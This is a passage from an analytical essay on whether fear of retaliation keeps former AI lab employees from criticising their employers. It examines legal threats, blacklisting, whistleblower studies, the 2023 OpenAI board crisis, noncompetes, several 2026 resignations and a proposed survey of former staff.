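Meta's arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams is much closer to what Hilton feared, since it was over a critical book she wrote. But it relied on a non-disparagement clause and involved a policy director, not an AI researcher. It is difficult to establish from public records how often labs have pursued former AI researchers for criticism, because arbitration is usually private and a lawyer's letter that persuades someone to withdraw an article leaves no court record.

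The legal claim a company brings does not always show why it sued. If a former employee quotes an internal test report to show that a model was unsafe, the lab can sue her for breach of confidentiality without mentioning her criticism. She might believe the lab would have ignored the same disclosure in a flattering article, but she would find that very hard to prove. This gives critics a reason to leave out documents and figures, even if they have never heard of a lab suing anyone for an opinion.

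A lab can also learn about former employees' conversations through lawsuits that don't involve those employees. In 2025, during its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legally binding demands for evidence) to several nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. Tyler Johnston, whose group, the Midas Project, received one, said it in effect covered every former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring. Achiam, who had argued in 2024 that labs let their staff speak freely about risk, still worked at OpenAI when the subpoenas became public. He objected to them openly, writing at the start that he did so "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career".

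## Careers, friendships and reputation

Achiam could have lost his job at OpenAI for speaking out. Someone who has already left may worry instead about her next job, or about friends who stayed. No contract creates these risks, so a company cannot remove them by releasing people from a clause.

### A small circle of employers

Researchers can work on the most capable models at only a few companies. Axios described these companies in August 2026 as a single connected ecosystem, in which labs invest in one another, buy one another's services and hire from the same small pool of researchers. Some researchers also return to labs they have left. The Information reported that Lilian Weng, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, was rejoining OpenAI. A former employee who criticises a lab may therefore be criticising a company she will later want to apply to, or her next manager's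 former colleagues.

How much this hurts her depends on whether the labs share opinions about people. Suppose that five labs might hire her, and that each has a 40% chance of turning her down because of an article she wrote. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is

0.4⁵ ≈ 1%.

If all five rely on the same gossip and reach the same decision, it is 40%. Gossip certainly exists. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's description of San Francisco as an "AI-researcher-college-town", where the same people work together during the week and socialise at weekends. But the labs compete fiercely for talent, so a lab hurts itself if it turns down a good researcher because she annoyed a rival.

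Much of the gossip that affects hiring passes through references. A formal reference often confirms little more than a job title and dates of employment, because an employer that writes something damaging risks a lawsuit. A phone call between two managers who used to work together can do more harm and leaves no record. Outside recruiters usually earn their fee only when a company hires someone, so they have a reason to put forward uncontroversial candidates.

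A manager may reject a critic for a job without meaning to punish her. If she published confidential test results from her last lab, a new employer can reasonably worry that she will do it again. A critic who only gave an opinion doesn't pose that risk, but a busy manager may not check whether she disclosed anything confidential.

Many former employees want to work for a nonprofit, but some nonprofits depend on the labs too. A former employee who joins an evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research may soften what she says to protect her new colleagues' access to the labs. Funders also have ties to the labs. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has long been one of the largest funders of AI safety work. It recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky later joined Anthropic. These ties don't show that it ever refused anyone a grant for criticising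 a lab, but an applicant who knows about them may avoid such criticism rather than risk losing a grant.

### What happened to thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker's study offers the best comparative evidence on how speaking out affects careers, though most of it comes from industries other than AI. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, most commonly intelligence and energy. They typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic sources.

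Most results are ranges because the sources often left a question open. The lower figure includes only the clear cases, and the upper figure also includes all the unclear ones.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation discouraged the person | 43–83% |
| Social costs discouraged the person | 47–77% |
| Doubt that anyone would act discouraged the person | 40–83% |
| The person suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
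| The person's career suffered | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on the person's career | 23–40% |
| The person's career benefited | 17–30% |
| The person sought anonymity | 13% |

Beri and Baker use "social costs" to mean a loss of standing, for example among colleagues who strongly disapprove of whistleblowing. They found them in 14 cases and fear of retaliation in 13, so disapproval seems to have discouraged whistleblowers about as often as fear of punishment did. They suggest that social costs may be high in AI because the industry is tight-knit.

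Career outcomes for the 30 whistleblowers were bad but mixed, and at least 40% had careers that were unharmed or improved. Only four sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. Beri and Baker attribute this low number partly to their choice of well-known cases, since a named person makes a better news story.

Choosing well-known cases could bias the career figures in either direction. Journalists like to write about ruined careers, but fame also brings book deals and job offers that an obscure whistleblower would not get. The sample is also small, so even if it represents the lists well, sampling error means the true share of listed whistleblowers whose careers suffered could plausibly be between about 27% and 73%.

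A bigger problem is that the study has no comparison group of people who stayed silent, so everyone in the sample had overcome whatever fear they had. Imagine 100 people who know of wrongdoing, 70 of whom fear retaliation. If 10% of the frightened people and 30% of the others report it, seven frightened people and nine others come forward. A study of those 16 would find fear in 44% of cases, although 70% of the original group were afraid. The 43% in Beri and Baker's sample could similarly understate how common fear is among everyone who knows of wrongdoing, and it cannot show how many people stayed silent out of fear.

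The study is an imperfect guide to former AI employees for two other reasons. At least 77% of the whistleblowers reported while they still worked for the organisation, which could dismiss them or harass them at work. Many reported fraud or safety violations, whereas a former lab employee often complains about something legal, so fewer people may feel obliged to defend her.

### Fear of Sam Altman in 2023

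The most detailed claims that people at a frontier lab feared its leader are about OpenAI. Its board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, and he returned five days later after most of the staff threatened to leave. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, was one of the four directors who voted to dismiss him. She gave her first long account of these events on a podcast in May 2024.

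According to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Toner cited fear as one reason staff supported Altman's return. She said people had seen him retaliate against critics and were afraid of what might happen to them. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'*, Zeff (2024) reports Toner's claim that two executives told the board in October 2023 that they could not trust Altman.

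Toner's most specific example was her own case. That October, she had co-written a paper that presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. According to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), she said that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. If so, he tried to punish her for published criticism. But a company can expect more discretion from a director than from someone who has left, so the episode is weaker evidence of how he would treat a former engineer. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that Toner also accused a company lawyer of trying to intimidate her during the crisis.

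Toner had an obvious interest in defending the board's decision, but other accounts support part of what she said. In December 2023 The Washington Post reported that several senior employees had complained of "psychological abuse" by Altman, according to The Daily Beast's *Senior OpenAI Leaders Claimed Sam Altman Was ‘Psychologically Abusive’ Before Ouster*. Fortune (2025), citing a book by the journalist Karen Hao, reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei, who now run a rival company, had used the same phrase about him after they left in 2020.

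The Post's reporting suggests other reasons why staff supported Altman. On Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, users identified as OpenAI staff described social pressure to sign the letter in which staff threatened to resign. Experienced employees also had money at stake, because his departure might have prevented them from selling their shares. Employees could therefore have signed out of fear of Altman, pressure from colleagues, interest in a coming share sale or real support for him.

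Worry that a complaint will achieve nothing can also keep people quiet, even if they have no fear for themselves. Ilya Sutskever had this worry when he wrote a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He said in a deposition that he had kept the memo from Altman because he expected him to find a way to make the board's discussions disappear. Sutskever then signed a letter calling for Altman's return. He later testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reported.

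Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, played down her concerns about Altman after The New York Times reported in 2024 that they had contributed to his dismissal. Toner said that some executives had since tried to minimise what they had told the board, and Transformer took her to mean Murati. By the 2026 trial, Murati no longer worked for Altman. She said in video testimony that he had "undermined" her and had not always told the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. She may have held back in 2024 because she was afraid, but an executive who has decided to stay also has good reason not to reopen a fight with her boss publicly, and in 2026 she was answering questions under oath.

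OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment on Toner's interview. Two members of the new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, wrote in The Economist that month that they rejected the former directors' criticisms and had found Altman forthcoming and collegial. They also relied on an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents.

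According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale blamed a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board. It found that the board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary does not mention retaliation, so it neither supports nor refutes Toner's claim that staff were afraid. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the investigation had not produced a written report, so outsiders have no fuller account to consult. OpenAI also announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline would have helped someone in the position of the two executives, but like Google's internal channels, it was not meant for people who had left.

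Former employees have less to fear from Altman than his staff did, but his influence extends beyond OpenAI. He used to run Y Combinator, a well-known investor in start-ups, and he knows many people who fund new technology companies. A former employee who hopes to start a company might reasonably prefer not to make an enemy of him, even if he would never try to stop her.

### Notice periods and noncompetes at Google DeepMind

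DeepMind's British contracts can delay a researcher's next job by up to a year. In March 2025 Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, wrote on X that every week a DeepMind employee asked him in despair how to escape a notice period or noncompete. He called the terms an abuse of power. The Tom's Hardware article *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing* suggests he may have been freer to speak because he was already a vice-president at Microsoft.

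According to heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*, two former employees told Business Insider that six-month noncompetes were common, including for some people who had worked on Google's Gemini models, and that senior researchers had year-long ones. DeepMind keeps paying people's salaries during the noncompete period. Google replied that its contracts matched market standards and that it used noncompetes selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

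These terms prolong the period in which a researcher could lose a job or income for public criticism, though they don't forbid it. During her notice period, she is still an employee, so Google can dismiss her. After that, she may depend on Google's payments until she can join a competitor. If she gives a critical interview two months into a year-long wait, her next employer has ten months to reconsider its offer. Depending on her contract, Google might also argue that she has broken its terms and stop paying her. If she waits until the year is over, her information will be a year old.

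Noncompetes matter most to people who want to move to another lab. They normally leave people free to join a university or campaign group, so they do little to restrain a researcher who plans to become a full-time critic. A noncompete that pays her a year's salary without requiring work could even help her by giving her time to write and consult a lawyer.

### Attacks on motives and competence

A company can respond to a former employee's criticism by criticising the employee. After Sarah Wynn-Williams published her memoir, Meta said that it had fired her for poor performance and toxic behaviour. A future employer may remember that description for longer than the contents of the book. Former employees may also be unable to answer such claims fully, because the documents that would show how well they did their jobs may be confidential.

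Companies often suggest that their critics are bitter, and some are. Beri and Baker found signs of a grudge in at least ten of their 30 cases and a moral motive in at least 26, so at least six people had both. A former employee's resentment of her old boss is therefore a poor reason to dismiss what she says about his safety tests. Hetzner wrote that Toner's remarks might look like sour grapes on their own, but that other people had made similarly damaging accusations.

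OpenAI has sometimes responded politely to criticism from departing employees. When Jan Leike, who co-led its superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The next day OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked him for his work. Leike was one of the best-known safety researchers, so few people in the field would have believed an attack on his competence. A junior engineer does not have a reputation that would protect her from such an attack.

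Critics may find the experience miserable even if their reputations survive. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, half of whom reported stress-related health problems such as insomnia and panic attacks.

### Evidence of blacklisting

Blacklisting means that employers refuse to hire someone because of what she said or did elsewhere, usually after sharing information about her. Sofia Liguori told the BBC that people were afraid of "putting their career at risk", IBTimes UK reported. Beth Barnes and Jacob Hilton mentioned informal ways labs could retaliate. All three spoke in general terms, and none named a researcher whom a lab had rejected for criticising another lab, or a manager who had warned a competitor about someone. Their remarks are evidence that people fear for their careers, but outsiders cannot use them to check whether a blacklist exists.

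Retaliation in hiring would be difficult to prove. A rejected applicant rarely learns the real reason, and a lab that receives many good applications can always say that someone else was better. The applicant would need a message between managers, or a witness willing to describe one.

Companies in other industries have kept blacklists secret for years. In 2009 Britain's data protection regulator raided the Consulting Association, which kept files on more than 3,000 construction workers for building companies to check before hiring. Some of the files recorded complaints about safety. The association had operated since 1993, and many of the workers had suspected a blacklist but couldn't prove it.

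Large technology companies have also made secret agreements about hiring. In 2010 six of them, including Google and Apple, settled with the US Justice Department over promises not to approach one another's staff. Those companies were trying to keep their employees, not to shut out critics, but the case shows that competitors can coordinate on hiring.

These examples show that blacklisting could happen in AI, but they are weak evidence that it does. The construction companies used a central file on thousands of workers whom they could easily replace. AI labs are competing for a few researchers, and a blacklist would require them to turn away people they badly want. A critic is more likely to lose an offer because one manager has heard that she is difficult, which requires no conspiracy and is even harder to prove.

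### What prominent critics did next

Well-known critics have generally found good work and stayed in the field. Leike joined Anthropic eleven days after he criticised OpenAI. Timnit Gebru founded a research institute, and Margaret Mitchell went to Hugging Face. Daniel Kokotajlo started a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, while Aschenbrenner started an investment fund. Toner continued to work on AI policy at Georgetown.

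Some other critics already had their next job when they spoke. Todor Markov was at Anthropic when he criticised Altman in his court declaration, and Hilton had left OpenAI more than a year before he wrote publicly about his exit agreement. Their careers show that a critic can remain employed, but they offer little evidence of how an employer would treat a critic who was still looking for a job.

Leike and Markov criticised OpenAI and worked for a competitor, which had no reason to object. A researcher who says that every frontier lab should slow down has no such option. Her most likely employers are universities, governments and nonprofits, which usually pay much less. She may well be happy to accept lower pay, but someone with a large mortgage might keep quiet to avoid it.

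Less well-known staff will probably not do as well. The public knows about Kokotajlo and Gebru partly because they found a new platform. An engineer who published one critical post and then spent a year looking for work would probably not appear on any list of prominent critics. She also has fewer senior friends to recommend her. If she is in the United States on an H-1B work visa, she generally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or change her immigration status, so even a short delay could force her to leave the country.

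The shortage of researchers protects those with rare skills much more than employees in operations or communications, who may know just as much about how a lab makes decisions. This protection may not last. Axios reported that some researchers worry about losing their bargaining power as AI systems take over more of their work. Someone who expects good jobs to become scarce has a reason to avoid offending employers, even if several would hire her today.

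## How much of the silence is fear

A former employee who never mentions her old lab may be protecting her career, or she may think the lab is doing a good job. Outsiders can't tell which from her silence alone. The difference matters because better legal protection might lead a frightened critic to speak, but it wouldn't change what someone with no criticism says.

### Reasons that have nothing to do with fear

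Former employees have at least six reasons other than fear to keep quiet. Someone who kept quiet for one of these reasons, and not at all out of fear, would behave in ways that a frightened person probably would not.

| Reason for silence | What one would expect to see if fear played no part |
|---|---|
| She agrees with the company | She has no criticism to offer even anonymously, and may defend the company to friends |
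| She has nothing new to say | She signs open letters or confirms other people's accounts, and speaks up if she learns something new |
| She keeps private conversations private | She criticises decisions openly but leaves out who said what, even when the speaker has no power over her |
| Details could help rivals or attackers | She briefs government experts in detail and speaks generally in public |
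| She thinks quiet influence works better | She keeps pressing people at the lab, and goes public if that fails |
| She wants to move on | She turns down requests to praise the company as well as requests to criticise it |

If fear keeps people silent, they should say more once they have some protection. About half a dozen former OpenAI employees talked to the reporter Kelsey Piper before the company released anyone from its ban on criticism, so some people evidently had things to say that they weren't saying in public. But people who dislike attention or don't want to embarrass their friends also have reason to talk privately, so these conversations don't prove that fear kept anyone from speaking publicly.

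Many former employees probably agree with the company. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers, which suggested that most were not concerned about that threat. The survey did not specifically sample people who had left frontier labs, though, and someone who is unconcerned about extinction can still object to a military contract or a rushed test.

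Even a former employee who is worried about AI may feel she has nothing to add, because the labs' own representatives now talk about catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development, told New York's city council in October 2026 that even a 1% chance of catastrophe would not be remotely acceptable (Boston 25 News, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). Someone who left OpenAI with the same opinion could reasonably doubt that repeating it would achieve much.

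Worry about helping rivals and attackers explains only some of the silence. An account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen could be dangerous to publish, but a complaint that the testers had too little time would not help an attacker. A former employee who keeps quiet about both must have another reason for withholding the complaint, and her confidentiality agreement is an obvious candidate.

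### When fear changes the decision

Many people have several of these reasons at once. Let b again be what speaking is worth to a former employee, f the cost she expects from retaliation, and o everything else that holds her back, such as loyalty to friends or a dislike of publicity. She stays silent when

b < f + o.

Removing the fear changes her decision only if b is greater than o. Imagine 80 former employees who have a serious concern and say nothing. Sixty of them are afraid, but 30 of those 60 would keep quiet even without the fear. A survey would find that 75% of the 80 are afraid, but complete protection from retaliation would lead only 30 of them, or about 38%, to speak.

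Either figure could answer the question of how much of the silence is fear. The 75% reflects how former employees feel, which is also what most of the available testimony is about. A legislator deciding whether a new law would help needs the 38%.

### Alex Turner's essay

Alex Turner's departure from Google DeepMind is a useful test because he criticised the company openly and explained what he had left out. Turner (2026), in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, describes months of trying to change Google's decisions from inside. In January 2026 he set out to stop the company selling cloud services to American immigration agencies, and he soon turned to its coming deal with the Pentagon too. He emailed the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, who never replied. He then organised a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist at the time, and about 250 colleagues signed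 it within a day or two.

He also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways to oversee how the military used Google's AI. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, passed it to senior policy staff, but Turner says it led to nothing before Google signed. Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei* reports that a Google spokesperson told Business Insider the company had been receptive to his ideas.

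Until then Turner had acted as if he thought quiet influence worked better. He went public after it failed, which is consistent with the table, and he did not sound frightened. He named Dean and Hassabis, and he criticised Stuart Russell, a famous AI researcher at whose lab he had worked for years, for promising a public statement and a poll that never appeared. He probably would have left Russell out if he had been anxious about his standing in the field.

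Yet Turner left out some material. He wrote that he never quoted anyone's private words without permission and described private conversations as briefly as he could. He said this "cut content which would have supported my arguments". He also declined to reproduce the whole petition, because he had told its signers that it was not public.

His explanation is believable because he applied the same rule to people outside Google, who could not fire him or sue him under his contract. Fear of Google would not explain why he protected what they said. The rule may also have helped him legally, since some of what colleagues told him was presumably confidential, but he appears to have followed it mainly out of a sense of obligation.

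Turner told readers that they could not verify his descriptions and should weigh them accordingly. Few critics are this explicit. If another former employee followed the same rule without saying so, readers might conclude that she was afraid or had no evidence.

### OpenAI staff and the super PAC

Turner failed to influence his employer from inside, but OpenAI employees had some success with theirs in the same year. The company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future and pledged another $25 million. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political group that may spend unlimited sums on elections, and it opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay" AI development.

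Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that staff raised concerns with the company's global affairs team and, at a tense meeting in May, pressed the team's chief to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the super PAC. On 1 June OpenAI published a statement distancing itself from the group. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that by the autumn Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give the second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction".

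Semafor's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages. In the leaked messages, employees warned management that the donations were damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to competitors such as Anthropic, according to a summary in Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026).

The episode is good evidence that staff can sometimes change a decision without resigning, so a researcher who keeps her criticism inside the company may be making a sensible choice. But the success was partial, since the group kept the first $25 million and Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) found it spending millions to influence at least 48 congressional races that October. Bad publicity was also pressuring Brockman, so it is hard to say how much the staff achieved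 on their own.

Not all OpenAI employees stayed quiet. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment there, said under his own name that he disliked a lot of what he had heard about the super PAC. The dispute was about a publicly reported political donation, so employees could discuss it without revealing how OpenAI builds or tests its models.

Former employees have much less of this kind of influence because they can no longer threaten to leave for Anthropic, as current staff could. They can still talk to old colleagues, or to executives who respect them, and some may keep their criticism private to preserve those conversations. Outsiders rarely hear about it when this works. The public learned what OpenAI's staff had written only because somebody leaked the messages. Nobody can count the successes, so it is hard to judge how often quiet influence is a good reason for public silence rather than an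 excuse.

### The survey that found 82%

The highest figure for silence in the industry comes from a survey by Movchan Agency, which published the results on its own blog. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 82% of the AI workers surveyed had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said it had happened more than once.

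That wording, which is Mousicos's paraphrase, is broad. An engineer who suspects that a model could help build a weapon would answer yes, and so would one who let an inflated number on a sales slide pass. One occasion in a career is enough. The question also combines silence with its cause, so it doesn't measure how many people stayed quiet because they were unsure of their facts.

Among workers who had stayed silent, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity or vesting. If each person could choose only one reason, 82% cited one of these two fears. If they could choose several, some may have chosen both, and the share could be as low as 42%. This range is equivalent to about 34% to 67% of everyone surveyed.

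The figures also depend on whom the agency reached. "AI workers" could mean researchers at frontier labs or include people who install chatbots for banks. In the same survey, 72% said they would support a pause on AI capability. That is surprising given the University College London survey, where most researchers seemed unconcerned about an existential threat. The surveys asked different questions, and a person can favour a pause for other reasons, but it would be rash to assume that either group resembles the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic.

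Even a perfect survey of this kind would cover current employees in internal meetings, who still have jobs and unvested equity to lose. Silence in a meeting also matters less than silence in public, because an employee who says nothing in front of colleagues can still talk to her manager afterwards. The 82% is some evidence that caution is common among people who work with AI, but it can't be used to estimate how many former lab employees are afraid to speak.

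### Jacob Coxon's resignation and testimony

If fear were overwhelming, few people would criticize their former employers as publicly as Jacob Coxon did. Coxon, a little-known engineer at Anthropic who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation in September 2026 in a series of social media posts that attracted attention around the world. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* reports that he warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

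Julie Menin, the speaker of New York's city council, wanted to pass several bills to regulate AI and had urged whistleblowers to testify. Coxon appeared at her request on 5 October, and Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo testified remotely. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to send representatives only after the council threatened them with subpoenas, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not attend despite receiving a subpoena.

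Coxon told the council, "We do not know how to control any AI system yet," according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. He thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, and said this could end in human extinction. He compared the labs to start-ups that release products quickly and fix them later, which he considered acceptable for a photo-sharing app but not for such a powerful technology.

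One of the council's ideas was a "kill switch" to shut down AI systems that had gone out of control. Coxon thought this might help in the short term but would not be enough, and that development of the most capable models had to slow down. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, appeared at the same hearing, so anyone still at Anthropic could watch a former colleague accuse the company of recklessness in front of one of its senior staff.

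Coxon's case is strong evidence against the idea that only famous people dare to criticise a lab. He was not well known, and he attacked two of the most important employers in his field within weeks of leaving. Press reports of his testimony include his opinions about the risk and a description of the companies' culture, but no internal test results or documents. His case shows that a former employee could call Anthropic reckless in public, but not whether he could safely have described a particular failed test.

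Resigning before his equity vested cost him a lot of money, but it may have made speaking out easier, because he had no Anthropic shares to worry about.

### What open critics have in common

Other people also spoke out in 2026. Dex Hunter-Torricke, who had run public relations at Google DeepMind, told Time that he had "only told half the story" about AI in that job (Perrigo, *In the Loop*, 2026). He now expected mass job losses and geopolitical upheaval within a decade. Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch resigned from DeepMind in October. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) cites a BBC report that other DeepMind staff had left or were preparing to leave.

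Some open critics were rich, senior or well known, or had a new job already arranged, but others spoke without these advantages. Hunter-Torricke had spent 15 years near the top of the technology industry, and Todor Markov was already working at Anthropic when he criticised Altman. Coxon, however, was neither senior nor famous, and Antena 3 reports that Turner had no other job lined up. William Saunders and Andrew Ho both spoke while much of their wealth was in shares they could not sell.

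None of these advantages is necessary for speaking out, though each may help. Nobody has published a comparison of critics with former employees who stayed silent, which would be needed to measure how much. If half of each group had a job waiting for them, for example, a job offer would not help explain who spoke out.

Many of these critics resigned over the issue they wanted to discuss, so they had already given up their jobs before they faced the risk of retaliation. They also tend to make arguments that depend little on secrets, such as criticism of a public military contract or the speed of the whole industry.

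The number of critics can rise even while fear gets worse. Suppose 200 people leave the labs in one year, 20% of them have a serious concern, and 10% of those speak, which makes four critics. A few years later, the labs are bigger and their technology is more alarming, so 600 people leave and 40% have a serious concern, but only 5% of those dare to speak. The share of concerned leavers who speak has halved, but the public now hears from 12 critics and could easily conclude that former employees have grown braver.

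In 2026, the Pentagon contracts and the attack on Hugging Face gave people new reasons to object to the labs' conduct, and politicians like Menin were looking for witnesses. Both changes made speaking out more worthwhile but no safer. Fear may also have weakened, because later critics attract less attention than the first and can see what happened to those before them. However, the three dismissals at OpenAI that autumn may have frightened people while Coxon's example encouraged them.

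### A survey of former employees

The evidence shows that fear affects some people. Saunders described his own fear of losing access to his shares, and others would talk only anonymously. Some silence has other causes. Neel Nanda said he had nothing to warn about, and Turner left things out to respect confidences. The evidence isn't enough to estimate what percentage of the silence is due to fear or to other causes. We know that 1% of OpenAI's former staff confirmed their release, but not how many of the others had a criticism to make, and the study of 30 whistleblowers included nobody who had stayed silent.

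A university or another independent body could get much closer by asking former employees directly. It could find them through professional profiles and the author lists of published papers, and should include people from operations and policy as well as researchers. It would have to ask about reasons for speaking or staying silent and never about the confidential facts themselves, so that nobody broke a contract by answering. Four questions would do most of the work:

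1. When you left, did you have a concern about the company that you thought the public should know?
2. Have you expressed it in public fully, partly or not at all?
3. Which reasons held you back, and which of them would have been enough alone?
4. Would you have said more if the company had released you in writing and guaranteed that you could sell your shares?

The researchers could vary the last question at random, offering some people only the release and others the guarantee as well. Any difference between the groups would suggest how much the shares matter, though people don't always predict their own behavior accurately.

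Some respondents might not admit to fear, and others might claim it because it sounds better than wanting the money. A list experiment can reduce the first problem. One randomly chosen group sees four ordinary reasons for silence and reports how many apply, but not which ones. Another group sees the same four plus "I was afraid the company would retaliate". If the averages are 1.6 and 2.0, about 40% of people were afraid, though nobody was asked to say so individually.

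This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 300 people in each group and typical variation in their answers, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points, compared with about four if all 600 answered a direct question honestly. The researchers could use both methods and compare the results.

The most frightened people might not reply. Suppose 40% of those contacted respond, and half of the respondents say they would have spoken if not for fear. The true share among everyone contacted could then be anywhere from 20%, if fear silenced none of the others, to 80%, if it silenced all of them. To narrow that range, the researchers could offer a random sample of those who had not replied more money and a much shorter questionnaire, and see whether their answers differed.

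## What the public learns, and what silence tells it

Until someone runs such a survey, the public has to rely on what a few former employees choose to say and on what gets out through anonymous sources, leaked messages and court cases. Much of this information is vague, and most of it comes from one kind of employee. It often arrives months or years late.

### General warnings and checkable claims

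The technology newsletter Platformer complained on the day the *Right to Warn* letter came out that OpenAI's critics had offered few details. It found one specific complaint in The New York Times's article about the group. Daniel Kokotajlo had said that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer accepted that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges seemed to lack detail, and expected readers to interpret the letter according to their existing views on AI safety.

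Platformer also objected that people who sign such letters say surprisingly little about what safe development would look like in practice. Confidentiality is a poor excuse, because a former employee can describe a good testing process without revealing her old lab's. Leopold Aschenbrenner published a 165-page paper the same day, and Platformer preferred it to the letter. But his paper was mostly about where the technology was heading, so the public still lacked information about OpenAI's conduct.

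Two people who resigned in the same week of February 2026 published statements that differ greatly in how much a reader can check. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her departure in The New York Times. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, posted a two-page, footnoted letter on X.

Hitzig objected to one decision, OpenAI's introduction of ads in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and to keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers. According to City AM's *Should we be worried that AI’s referees are leaving the pitch?*, it had also promised to keep private conversations from advertisers. Hitzig predicted that these promises would not last, because the company was creating "strong incentives to override its own rules" (quoted in Tech Brew's *One exit after another*).

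Anyone can see whether ChatGPT's ads have labels. Outsiders could also test whether ads affect the answers, though they would need many comparisons. Only people inside OpenAI or its advertisers are likely to know whether conversations have leaked, so even a precise promise can be hard to verify.

Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI and other crises, and that he had often seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, including in himself and in society at large. He named no decision that he thought Anthropic had got wrong. Readers therefore cannot tell how far the letter is an accusation against the company, and Anthropic had no factual claim to deny. Sharma may have wanted only to explain a personal choice. He planned to study poetry and become "invisible", so he was unlikely to add details later.

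Hitzig could be specific partly because OpenAI had announced its advertising plans. Her experience at the company makes her prediction more credible, but a well-informed outsider could have made the same argument from the same promises. A former employee adds most to public knowledge when she reports a fact that outsiders could not have found, but her confidentiality agreement usually forbids this.

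### Who speaks

Goldman reported that most of the twelve former OpenAI employees who asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit in April 2025 had worked in AI safety, alignment research or policy. People who sold OpenAI's products, ran its data centres or handled its customers' data are much rarer among its public critics. Safety researchers are well placed to notice a hurried test, so their prominence partly reflects expertise. But many of them chose the work because they already worried about AI, and they may judge an ambiguous case more harshly than their colleagues would. The public hears a lot from them about safety tests but very little about other matters, such as how a lab looks after customers' data.

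Video interviews by Palisade Research have a similar bias. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi observes that such interviews tend to be with former employees, because labs discourage current ones from discussing extinction. He attributes this mainly to cultural pressure and sometimes to a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. If he is right, the interviews leave out many people who are worried but think their own lab is doing better than its rivals would.

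The range of critics widened in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a model. Robert O'Callahan left Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought the technology was already advancing too quickly. He said he had enjoyed the work and loved his colleagues.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned that October. He wrote that the companies were not being "nearly careful enough", and called for a change in their culture as well as new rules. thezvi writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson is not especially worried about human extinction and objects to more ordinary kinds of carelessness. Companies will find it harder to attribute a complaint to one anxious faction if people with different jobs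 and fears make it.

### Late and second-hand facts

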